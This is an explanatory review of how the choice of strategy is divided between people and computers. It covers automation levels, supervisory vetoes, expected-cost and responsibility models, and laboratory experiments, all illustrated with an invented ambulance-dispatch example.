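# Who should choose the strategy when a computer can: dividing decisions between people and machines

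## What choosing a strategy means, and the ways to divide the choice

Function allocation is the division of work between people and machines. It is one of the main concerns of human factors, the field that studies how people and technical systems work together. As long as machines supplied force or followed fixed routines, people decided what to do, and designers only had to decide how much of it machines would carry out. When a computer can work out a course of action, designers must also decide who should choose it. Designers of cockpits, control rooms, missile defences and AI software have answered this differently, and many have had people and computers share the choice in some way.

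An invented example illustrates the parts of the choice. A river runs through a city. The west bank has a large hospital and seven ambulances, and the east bank has a small hospital and five ambulances. At ten past five on a Saturday, a lorry hits the main bridge and the police close it. The dispatcher has to reroute the fleet, and the ambulance service requires a crew to reach every life-threatening call within eight minutes. Three plans look workable. East-bank patients could still go to the large hospital by the longer route over the northern bridge. The two banks could run as separate areas, each with its own hospital. Or two ambulances could cross to the east bank now, before the traffic gets worse, and crews could choose a hospital for each patient. The dispatcher knows that a football match beside the northern bridge finishes at half past five, but the routing software has no record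 of it.

A strategy is a course of action for reaching a given goal. Here the goal is to reach life-threatening calls within eight minutes, which the service set long ago and nobody reconsiders that afternoon. Working out the three plans is option generation, picking one of them is selection, and carrying it out (radioing the crews, changing their routes, warning the small hospital) is execution. Allocation is the way a system divides these functions between person and computer. The functions are easier to separate than everyday talk of "deciding" suggests. The dispatcher could think up the plans and let the software pick the one with the shortest predicted times, or the software could draw up the plans and let the dispatcher pick.

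The line between strategy and execution depends on how detailed the person's orders are. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, calls this the granularity of control. It ranges from manual control, where the person specifies everything, to goal-based control, where the person gives only a high-level goal. In between is "playbook" control, where the person calls for a prepared pattern of behaviour, called a play, and either fixes the method or leaves it to the machine. The dispatcher still chooses the strategy by calling for "two separate areas" and letting the software decide which ambulance waits on which corner, but leaves that choice to the software by entering only the eight-minute target. The boundary is no clearer for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang,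 2025) lists the line between long-term and short-term planning among the questions that developers still have to answer.

### Functions, levels and stages

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided control work into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. They meant the scheme to fit many kinds of task, and tested it in a simulated one. Since the person, the computer or both can perform each function, the scheme allows 81 arrangements, though many would make little sense in practice. Because selection is a separate function, a designer can move it from person to computer without changing the other three.

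The older and better-known scheme is a ladder of ten levels of automation, running from "the person does everything" to "the computer does everything". Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table follows the later wording that Cummings (2014) reprints in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, and adds a column on selection.

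| Level | What the computer does | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person |
| 2 | Lists all the alternatives | Person, from a full list |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Person, from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Person, who can ignore the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Computer proposes, person approves |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer, unless the person objects in time |
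| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Computer |

The choice passes from the person to the computer between levels 4 and 7 of the ladder. Above that, the steps differ mainly in what the computer tells the person afterwards. Level 3 deserves more caution than its low number suggests, because a computer that shortens a list has already made part of the choice, and the dispatcher may never learn that a fourth plan existed. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) later gave a nine-step version in which the computer at level 3 ranks the alternatives, so the person can still see all of them. Neither version has a step at which the person generates the options and the computer chooses among them.

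In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the single ladder with four stages, each with its own level of automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists the stages as information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. For the dispatcher these would be locating the ambulances, predicting travel times, choosing a plan and sending the orders. The paper's example is THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. It has relatively high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, so a person controls the firing, but only after the computer has done much of the choosing.

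This model has no separate stage for generating options. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count listing possible courses of action as information automation, provided that the computer does not commit to one or attach values to them. Once it ranks them, they count it as decision automation. They support this distinction with a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, in which participants matched friendly units against enemy units on a simulated battlefield. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three others gave a ranked list of every pairing, the top three, or the single best. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three of these versions but not with the plain list. So even a complete list can steer the selection if the computer has ranked it. Parasuraman and his colleagues recommend automating information work heavily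 where the software is reliable, but automating decisions that put lives at risk only to a moderate level, with a person making the final choice.

When each stage has its own level of automation, a single number is no longer enough to rank two systems. Researchers therefore use the degree of automation, which ranks systems by both their levels and how late in the decision process the automation reaches. (The National Academies treat "level" and "degree" as synonyms.) Software that predicts every travel time but does nothing else has a lower degree of automation than software that also picks the plan.

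Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to such scales in 2002, arguing that dividing up functions treats people and computers as interchangeable parts, when a new machine changes the work of everyone around it. Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale forces more automation to mean less human control, and proposes separate axes for the two so that designers can aim high on both. A dispatch program that recalculates every route in a second and lets the dispatcher redirect any ambulance would score well on each. This objection has less force for selection itself, because when the dispatcher and the software prefer different plans, only one can go out over the radio. The National Academies also report that Kaber and Endsley defended the scales in 2018, arguing that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and that either the computer (adaptive automation) or the person (adaptable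 automation) can change the level during the work.

### The dispatcher's job under five allocations

Suppose first that the dispatcher chooses alone, at level 1. The dispatcher has to know where twelve ambulances are, which calls are waiting, how traffic is moving and what the small hospital can treat, and has to think up plans while the phones ring. The dispatcher takes the football match into account without any special effort, but may settle on the first plan that seems workable and never think of sending two ambulances across early. Even so, Cummings points out that under time pressure a good-enough plan now can be better than an optimal one that arrives late and rests on wrong assumptions.

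When a computer lists the options, at level 2 or 3, the dispatcher no longer has to invent the plans or estimate the times. The screen shows three plans, each with predicted response times for the next two hours. The dispatcher must now know what the figures leave out. Cummings points out that route planners find the quickest path from the variables their designers thought to include, and may have no information about an accident or bad weather that makes the path slow or impassable. Here the predictions are based on an ordinary Saturday on the northern bridge. The dispatcher has to notice this, rate that plan lower and ask whether the list is missing anything. People do not reliably ask, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that users of decision automation may stop looking for alternatives beyond those on the screen.

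At levels 4 and 5 the computer recommends a single plan, which is to send everyone over the northern bridge. At level 4 the dispatcher still gives the orders, while at level 5 clicking "approve" sends them. The dispatcher now checks one plan instead of comparing several. To check it properly, they need to think of at least one alternative themselves, because the screen no longer shows any. A dispatcher with nine callers on hold may accept the plan without doing so. This tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence points against it, is called automation bias. Here, the other evidence is a fixture list the dispatcher read that morning.

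A veto system, at level 6, shows the same plan with a sixty-second countdown. To stop the plan, the dispatcher has to see the message, understand the plan, remember the match and press a button before the minute is up. If the dispatcher is too busy to respond, the plan goes ahead, whereas at level 5 it would wait for approval. Sheridan raises the same worry about air traffic control, where an alert may leave a controller too little time to drop another task, take in the situation, decide and contact the aircraft.

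At level 7, the computer acts and then reports, so the ambulances are already turning north when the dispatcher reads the report. The plan starts within seconds of the closure, and the dispatcher stays free to answer calls. To correct the mistake, however, the dispatcher must recognise it from the report, know how to cancel the orders, and find a new plan for a fleet that has moved. Some of the better options may be gone by then, because two ambulances in a queue outside a stadium cannot cross to the east bank in time.

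The match makes this example favour the dispatcher. Suppose instead that the software had live traffic data and the dispatcher wrongly remembered that roadworks had closed a lane on the northern bridge. Then letting the dispatcher overrule the computer could make the plan worse. We would need evidence about particular people, computers and tasks to know which situation is more common.

### In, on and out of the loop

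In all five versions, the dispatcher needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. It begins with knowing that the bridge has closed, but the dispatcher changes the plan because they can predict that the northern bridge will jam at half past five.

A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until that person has decided, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. The dispatcher is in the loop when choosing alone, choosing from a list or approving a recommendation, and on the loop under the veto and report arrangements. These are formal positions, and a person can hold either without paying attention. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) classes accepting or rejecting a computer's actions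 as out-of-the-loop performance, along with watching for a critical event. By that definition, a dispatcher who spends the evening approving plans is out of the loop, even though each plan needs a human decision.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over a task that automation has been doing for them. The National Academies attribute it to poor monitoring, misplaced trust, systems that give too little feedback about what they are doing, and the lower engagement that comes with higher automation. Part of the problem is attention, which Cummings says people can keep focused for only about 20 to 30 minutes. Employers also usually install automation so that people can do something else. The National Academies note that clearer displays help only after the person has looked at them.

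Researchers separate routine performance, which is how well the person and computer do together while the automation works as intended, from failure performance, which is how well the person does when the automation stops or is wrong. The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance and worsens failure performance. It is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. If the hypothesis holds for the choice of strategy, a dispatch centre that automates this choice could have better response times in routine work but cope worse when the software makes a mistake.

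### From the Fitts list to AI agents

Systematic work on dividing tasks between people and machines began with a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. The list compared people with "present-day machines" in eleven statements, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them all. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the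 list implies that a person should choose the strategy for a closed bridge, because the choice takes improvisation and judgment.

The 1951 report treated the list as temporary, since nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Fitts called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962, and Sheridan judged it well out of date by 2014. De Winter and Dodou still defend it as a fair description of how designers behave, since they automate a function when the machine does it better. As a rule for choosing the strategy, though, it would hand over the choice wherever the computer's plans were better on average, without considering the effect on the person who remains. The 1951 report also warned about this effect. It advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines failed, and observed that sound decisions in an emergency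 depend on having followed the traffic for a short time beforehand. Bainbridge (1983) made the difficulty famous as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which routine work no longer gives the operator practice in handling.

The 1978 levels made the choice between person and machine a matter of degree, and the 2000 stages allowed a different degree for each part of the work. Writers on AI agents have since taken up both ideas. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator can edit the agent's draft plan and take over any task. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent leads, and can pause the work or ask for changes but may have no means of taking control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck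 or reaches a step that someone has marked as risky, and an observer can only watch. The agent takes over selection at around the consultant level. An approver also has less say than the person at level 5 of the 1978 scale, who approves the plan itself, because an approver may see only a single risky step and never the strategy behind it.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their five roles to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels and matches them to ranges on the 1978 scale. The same term can still mean different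 things on different scales. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists both the five user roles, which include the user as "consultant", and an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that uses "consultant" for an AI that acts only when a person calls on it.

### Three tests of an allocation

An allocation must lead to good choices soon enough to be useful. A fair test compares the person and computer together with either of them alone, and it must include days when the computer is wrong. It also needs a standard for judging the choices, which can be hard to set. Cummings notes that in uncertain conditions it is often unclear what an optimal solution would be, and the ambulance service can never rerun that Saturday with a different plan.

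A person is engaged if they stay involved enough to notice an error and correct it. Good results on ordinary days cannot show whether a dispatcher is engaged, because as long as the software is right, a dispatcher who has stopped checking gets the same results as one who checks everything.

Accountability concerns who answers for the result. If a patient dies in an ambulance outside the stadium, a dispatcher who chose the route alone has to explain that decision. A dispatcher who let a sixty-second countdown expire while talking to another caller made much less of a decision, and the software's supplier may reply that a person was supervising it. Sheridan calls such cases murky and asks system developers for clear rules on authority and responsibility. One demand that such rules might meet is for "meaningful human control", which means that people should have the knowledge, time and power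 to make the decisions they answer for.

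## Formal models of when to hand over the choice and who is responsible for it

A designer who knows how often the person and the computer make each kind of error, and how much harm each kind does, can multiply the two and add up the results to compare their expected losses. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, how common failures are, and the harm from wrong decisions and benefit from right ones.

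The argument implies that the computer should choose the strategy when the gain in routine cases exceeds the probability of failure times the harm a failure would do. Only the computer's extra failures count, because the person would also get some of the hard cases wrong.

### The expected cost of each chooser

The following figures for the ambulance service are invented. Out of 1,000 rerouting decisions, 950 are ordinary and 50 are unusual, like those on the Saturday of the football match. The computer chooses well in 95% of the ordinary cases but only 20% of the unusual ones. The dispatcher chooses well in 85% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the unusual ones.

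| | Computer chooses | Dispatcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 950 ordinary cases | 47.5 | 142.5 |
| Errors in 50 unusual cases | 40 | 15 |
| All errors | 87.5 | 157.5 |
| Total cost if an unusual error costs 10 times an ordinary one | 447.5 | 292.5 |

The computer makes far fewer errors overall. Compared with the dispatcher, it avoids 95 ordinary errors and makes 25 more unusual ones. The two come out level when 25 unusual errors cost as much as 95 ordinary ones, so the dispatcher is the better chooser once an unusual error costs more than 3.8 times an ordinary one. As a formula, the computer should choose when

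(1 − p) × g > p × d × k

Here p is the share of cases that are unusual (0.05), g is the computer's lead in accuracy in ordinary cases (0.10), d is the dispatcher's lead in accuracy in unusual cases (0.50), and k is the harm from an error in an unusual case divided by the harm from an error in an ordinary one.

An error in an ordinary case might delay one crew by two minutes, while an error in an unusual case might leave half the fleet in a queue outside a stadium, so the second could plausibly do 10 times as much harm. Even then, the computer would be the better chooser if fewer than about 2% of cases were unusual.

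Letting the computer choose in ordinary cases and the dispatcher in unusual ones would reduce the total cost further, to 197.5. But someone has to recognise an unusual case when it arrives, and software with no record of the match would treat that Saturday as an ordinary one.

### Adding a supervisor with a veto

A veto is a way of getting some of that benefit without sorting the cases in advance. Suppose the computer chooses and the dispatcher can stop it. To keep the sums simple, assume that the dispatcher vetoes only bad choices in unusual cases and always finds a good plan instead. If the dispatcher catches a share c of the computer's 40 unusual errors, the total cost at a ratio of 10 is

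47.5 + 400 × (1 − c)

This is lower than the 292.5 for the dispatcher choosing alone only if c is above about 39%. If the dispatcher catches half the errors, the cost is 247.5, which is lower than either the dispatcher or the computer could achieve alone. If the dispatcher catches a fifth, the cost is 367.5, and the service would do better to let the dispatcher choose alone.

The share of bad plans the dispatcher has to catch rises from 39% to about 60% if an error in an unusual case is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, rather than 10 times. This threshold also rises if the dispatcher can't always find a better plan after spotting a bad one. If they manage it only 70% of the time, the threshold at a ratio of 10 is about 55%. Wrongly overruling the computer matters less in this example. If the dispatcher always found a good replacement for a bad plan, but overruled one in ten of the computer's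 good choices in ordinary cases and then chose with their usual accuracy, the threshold would be about 42%.

A designer therefore has to include the dispatcher's engagement in the efficiency calculation, along with each chooser's accuracy, because the same software is worth having at a catch rate of 50% but not at 20%.

### Bainbridge's argument that the catch rate falls

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives several reasons to expect supervisors to catch fewer errors as automation improves. One is that people lose the knowledge they would need. An operator needs a good understanding of the process to work out a new strategy for an unusual situation. People build up that understanding by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they use it less often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual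 operators, which the next generation would not have.

Supervisors also lack an up-to-date picture of the situation, and Fitts's 1951 report warned that decisions in an emergency depend on one. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Attention fades after half an hour of watching, and keeping a log does not restore it, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

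The last difficulty is that if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see how a human could judge which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

In the worked example, suppose an upgrade raises the computer's accuracy in unusual cases from 20% to 40%, so that it makes 30 costly errors instead of 40. Before the upgrade, a dispatcher who caught half of the errors kept the total cost at 247.5. If seeing fewer errors makes the dispatcher less watchful, and they now catch only a fifth, the cost rises to 287.5. The upgrade makes the service worse whenever the catch rate falls below a third.

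The argument applies to choosing strategies only as far as its premises hold there. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process control, with examples from flight decks, and gives no measured rate at which the ability to choose a strategy declines. The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays where very little happens. It therefore fits a dispatcher watching for a rare countdown better than one who approves a plan every few minutes, who is more like the operator filling in the log. Bainbridge also points out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Skill declines when people rarely have to step in, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

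The "impossible task" assumes that a person can check the computer only by redoing its work. A dispatcher who knows about the football match can reject the northern bridge without recalculating any travel times. But without information that the software lacks, the dispatcher is in the position Bainbridge describes.

Automation can also free people to think about strategy. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse attributed the extra planning to the autopilot taking care of the flying. The autopilot automated the execution and left the pilot to choose what to do.

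The decline is not inevitable either. Bainbridge suggests letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. In the cost model, if the dispatcher chose in a tenth of the ordinary cases for practice, the service would make 9.5 more ordinary errors per 1,000 decisions. At a cost ratio of 10, the practice breaks even if it raises the catch rate by 2.4 percentage points. Bainbridge also suggests that the computer should decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

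The calculation changes more if the computer is also better in unusual cases. If it chose well in 80% of them, it would beat the dispatcher in both kinds of case, and so overall at any cost ratio. At a ratio of 10, its errors would cost 147.5 with no supervisor. A falling catch rate would do less damage because there would be fewer errors to catch, but wrong vetoes would matter more. A supervisor who caught a quarter of the computer's ten unusual errors would save 25. If they also overruled one in ten of its good choices and then chose with their usual accuracy, the new errors would cost slightly more than 25. Supervision would still be worthwhile if the dispatcher knew things the computer did not and used the veto only in those cases.

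### Measuring how much the person contributed

Expected cost has no term for who answers for the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure one part of this. Role responsibility is the set of duties for which a person answers to others. Causal responsibility is how much the person actually influences what happens, and the two can come apart. ResQu measures causal responsibility with information theory:

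Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Z is the action that the person and computer together end up taking.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements that the computer collects.
- Yₐ is the computer's analysis, which gives a probability for each possible state of the world.
- Yₛ is the action that the computer selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which is how uncertain an observer would be about the action before it happened. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible actions, where p(z) is the probability of each. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of one bit.
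- H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows everything the computer measured, concluded and selected. The model assumes that nothing else in the system is random, so whatever remains comes from the person.

The score is 0 when the computer's variables settle the action completely, and 1 when they give no clue to it.

Suppose the software recommends each of two plans in 500 of 1,000 cases. The dispatcher has full formal authority, since nothing happens until they give the order, but overrules the software only twice, once in each direction. Each plan therefore goes ahead 500 times, so H(Z), the uncertainty about which plan goes ahead, is one bit. Once an observer knows the recommendation, the chance that the dispatcher does something else is 1 in 500, which leaves about 0.021 bits of uncertainty. The dispatcher's causal responsibility is therefore about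 2%. If the dispatcher overruled 100 recommendations, 50 in each direction, that responsibility would be about 47%.

The same formula applies when the computer only draws up the options. Suppose the software shortlists three of twelve possible plans, and the dispatcher is equally likely to pick any of the three. Suppose also that the shortlists vary so that, in the long run, each of the twelve plans is chosen equally often. The dispatcher makes every final choice but scores only 44% (log₂ 3 divided by log₂ 12), because the shortlist has already removed more than half of the uncertainty.

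A high score does not mean that the person chose well. A dispatcher who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who carefully checked every recommendation and agreed with them all would score zero, the same as one who had stopped looking. The score also does not reflect the stakes of each decision. In the earlier example, a supervisor who caught half of the computer's unusual errors would change only 20 decisions in 1,000. If there were two equally common plans, the supervisor would score about 14%, even though those changes would cut the total cost by 45%.

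Measures of authorship have a similar weakness. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested a score that credits writers according to how much their prompt helps a language model predict the finished text. A prompt made up of a title and a few random identification codes for the model to copy scored higher than one containing the article's key ideas. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted mathematics, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless the people reporting it specify what it measures. ResQu meets this condition, since it measures the person's unique influence on which action happens, averaged over many cases.

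### What the model predicts, and two experiments

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system in which a computer classifies what it detects as a target or not, and a person decides whether to fire. They proved that, on their assumptions, the person's share of responsibility falls as the computer gets better at telling targets from other things, even though the person's formal role stays the same. This is because a sensible person relies more on a better computer, so their decisions are easier to predict from its output. If the computer is more than twice as sensitive as the person and both weigh errors in the same way, the person's share is below 20%. If it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero.

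The share rises again if the person and the computer's designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is, because the person then has reason to distrust even accurate advice. In this model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the person objects. But the model leaves out time pressure, which makes a sixty-second veto harder to use than a request for approval.

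Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these predictions with behaviour. Sixty students played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed how the computer had classified the item. Half of the students had a harder version of the task. Every student worked with two computers, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

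| Student's ability | Computer | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except where weak students had an accurate computer. These students relied on themselves far more than they should have and did worse than if they had followed the coloured square, so their larger share was a sign of poor judgement. A second experiment with 30 students repeated the result. The measured share was 43%, and the predicted share was again 12%. Participants' ratings of their own contribution followed the measured shares, but depended most on how good they thought the computer was.

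The task was much simpler than choosing a strategy. It had two possible answers, and the students learned after each trial whether they were right, which a dispatcher seldom does. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a large human share as a goal in itself.

### Responsibility for a single event

An average over many decisions cannot settle who was responsible for one death. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for single events in which the person had the final say. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares what a rational person would believe from all the information with what they would believe from the computer's information alone and from their own alone. The closer the belief based on all the information is to the one based on the computer's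 alone, the smaller the person's share. The second measures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It is 1 for the action with the highest expected value and falls towards 0 for worse ones.

In their example, a warning system reports a danger. The probability that the danger is real is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. The person ignores the warning, but the danger turns out to be real. By this measure, the person supplied 79% of the information behind the decision. Ignoring the warning was still the best choice available, so it scores 1 for reasonableness, and the person did nothing wrong despite having a large causal share.

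The reasonableness score uses the exponential of the payoffs, so it changes if a designer counts every cost and benefit in units ten times smaller, even though the decision is the same. Both measures also need probabilities that an investigator would have to reconstruct afterwards.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) offers another measure of causal influence, for people and machines that move around each other. It treats them all alike instead of dividing responsibility between a human and the automation, and it suits vehicles at a junction better than a choice between plans. Measuring causal influence does not determine who should answer for the harm. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on work shared with AI, argues that a record of contributions can serve as evidence about accountability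 but cannot resolve it. Experiments have directly studied the separate question of how observers assign blame in practice.

### Can high automation and high human control coexist?

In ResQu, the person's share shrinks as the computer improves. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, places everyday devices on the two axes described earlier, automation and human control. A phone camera is high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the user frames the picture and can tap the screen to move the focus. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and little human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano has little automation and high human control, because the point is to do it oneself. Shneiderman wants safeguards against both too much automation and too much human control, since either can be dangerous.

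In these examples, the person and the machine mostly control different things. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, describes satellite navigation, where the driver enters a destination, the software proposes routes and the driver picks one. The article also divides control by time, as when a Mars rover steers around obstacles by itself while controllers on Earth choose where it goes. Automating execution in this way leaves the choice of strategy to people and may give them more time to think about it.

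The claim is weaker when software generates the options. A driver who sees three routes has more help than one with a paper map, but the shortlist example shows how much influence can pass to the software that draws up the list. Designers can reduce this influence by letting people add their own options.

It is weakest for selection, since only one plan can go ahead. Shneiderman's principle that actions should be reversible helps if the dispatcher can easily change the plan later, as a photographer can take another picture, but it helps less once the ambulances are in the queue. A designer can also divide the selection into smaller choices. In Shneiderman's example, a pain-relief pump lets the patient ask for more medicine while the machine chooses a safe dose, so each controls part of the treatment.

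This also explains why ResQu and Shneiderman's framework seem to conflict. In ResQu, the person's share of responsibility declines in a case where the person and the computer make the same judgement about the same object. A camera's choice of exposure does not help predict what the photographer will point it at, so better automatic exposure need not reduce the photographer's share.

A system does not rank high on the control axis just because people have formal authority over it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, insists that people keep ultimate authority when they collaborate with AI, but the dispatcher who overruled two recommendations in 1,000 had that authority. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader could react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman acknowledges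 that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy, and that loss of skill and vigilance remain difficult problems.

### Where the numbers would have to come from

All of these models depend on measuring how often each chooser is right, which is hard for unusual cases because they are by definition scarce. Suppose the ambulance service had tested both choosers on 50 unusual cases and found, as above, that the computer was right in 20% and the dispatcher in 70%. By ordinary statistics, the computer's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the dispatcher's from 56% to 81%. Across those ranges, the break-even cost ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 8.

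The catch rate is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the allocation. If Bainbridge is right, a rate measured in the first month of supervised operation will be too high for the third year. Only records of deployed systems can show what supervisors catch after long use. ResQu has a similar problem, since it assumes that the person and the computer behave stably over time. In the laboratory, Douer and Meyer could let people practise before scoring them, but the behaviour of a dispatch service that keeps updating its software may never become stable. For such systems, they recommend repeating the calculation at different times and checking how much the result changes when the inputs change.

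Records of past decisions don't show how bad one kind of error is relative to another. Someone has to judge how many two-minute delays are as bad as one fleet stuck outside a stadium, and the software's designers may judge it differently from the dispatcher. In their second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave the students one accurate computer that weighted errors as they did, and another that was set so strongly against passing defective items that only about half of those it flagged were defective. The students' measured share of the decision was 43% with the first and 85% with the second.

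## Laboratory experiments on who generates and who selects

Real emergencies are too rare and too varied to show precisely how well people take over from a computer. In a laboratory, researchers can make the automation fail at a chosen moment and compare people who had different amounts of help before the same failure. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, did this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice using rules drawn from human expertise. After the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris suggest that one cause was that people shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

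The group with a "consensual" expert system had the greatest loss. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compares this system to an aid that carries out its own recommendation once the person agrees. People in this group had a formal say in every decision, like the dispatcher who clicks "approve". But such an aid takes over several functions at once, so this result alone does not show which of them people most need to keep.

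### Moving one function at a time

Endsley and Kaber tried to separate the functions in an experiment reported in 1999 in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Kaber and Endsley had apparently described the same experiment in 1997. The experiment used ten levels of automation, a different set from the ten in the 1978 scale.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
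|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
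| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Levels 9 and 10 differ only in monitoring, which the person shares at level 9 but not at level 10. Levels 3, 5 and 7 differ only in who generates the options. Levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in who selects one, and so do levels 7 and 9.

Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. They earned rewards for the boxes they eliminated and received penalties for those that got through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy for choosing among them. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation stopped three times at random and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three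 times while the student answered questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

In routine operation, students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped only with execution, at levels 2 and 3, than under manual control or when the computer also helped with strategy. When the automation stopped, students who had been queuing boxes for the computer to process, at levels 3 and 8, were slower to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and paying too little attention to the present. Students at level 3 generated every option and made every selection, so choosing the strategy did not protect people from the out-of-the-loop problem when the computer carried it out.

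Students did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options may have overloaded the students, but that can't be the whole explanation, because students performed best at levels 2 and 3, where they generated all the options themselves. Perhaps comparing one's own ideas with someone else's takes longer than using either set alone. For the ambulance dispatcher, this would be a drawback of adding plans to the software's list, which otherwise looks like a good way to limit the software's influence. However, the result depends on the measure, since students let the fewest boxes through at levels 7 and 8, and level 8 used joint generation.

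Whether the person or the computer selected made little difference to performance. When the computer selected, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher. Students at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared the selection, better understood which boxes mattered most and which they had finished. Kaber and Endsley explain the improvement by saying that selecting took up time that the other students could spend watching the screen. Situation awareness improved only on questions about what the situation meant, and students' ability to predict what would happen next did not differ significantly.

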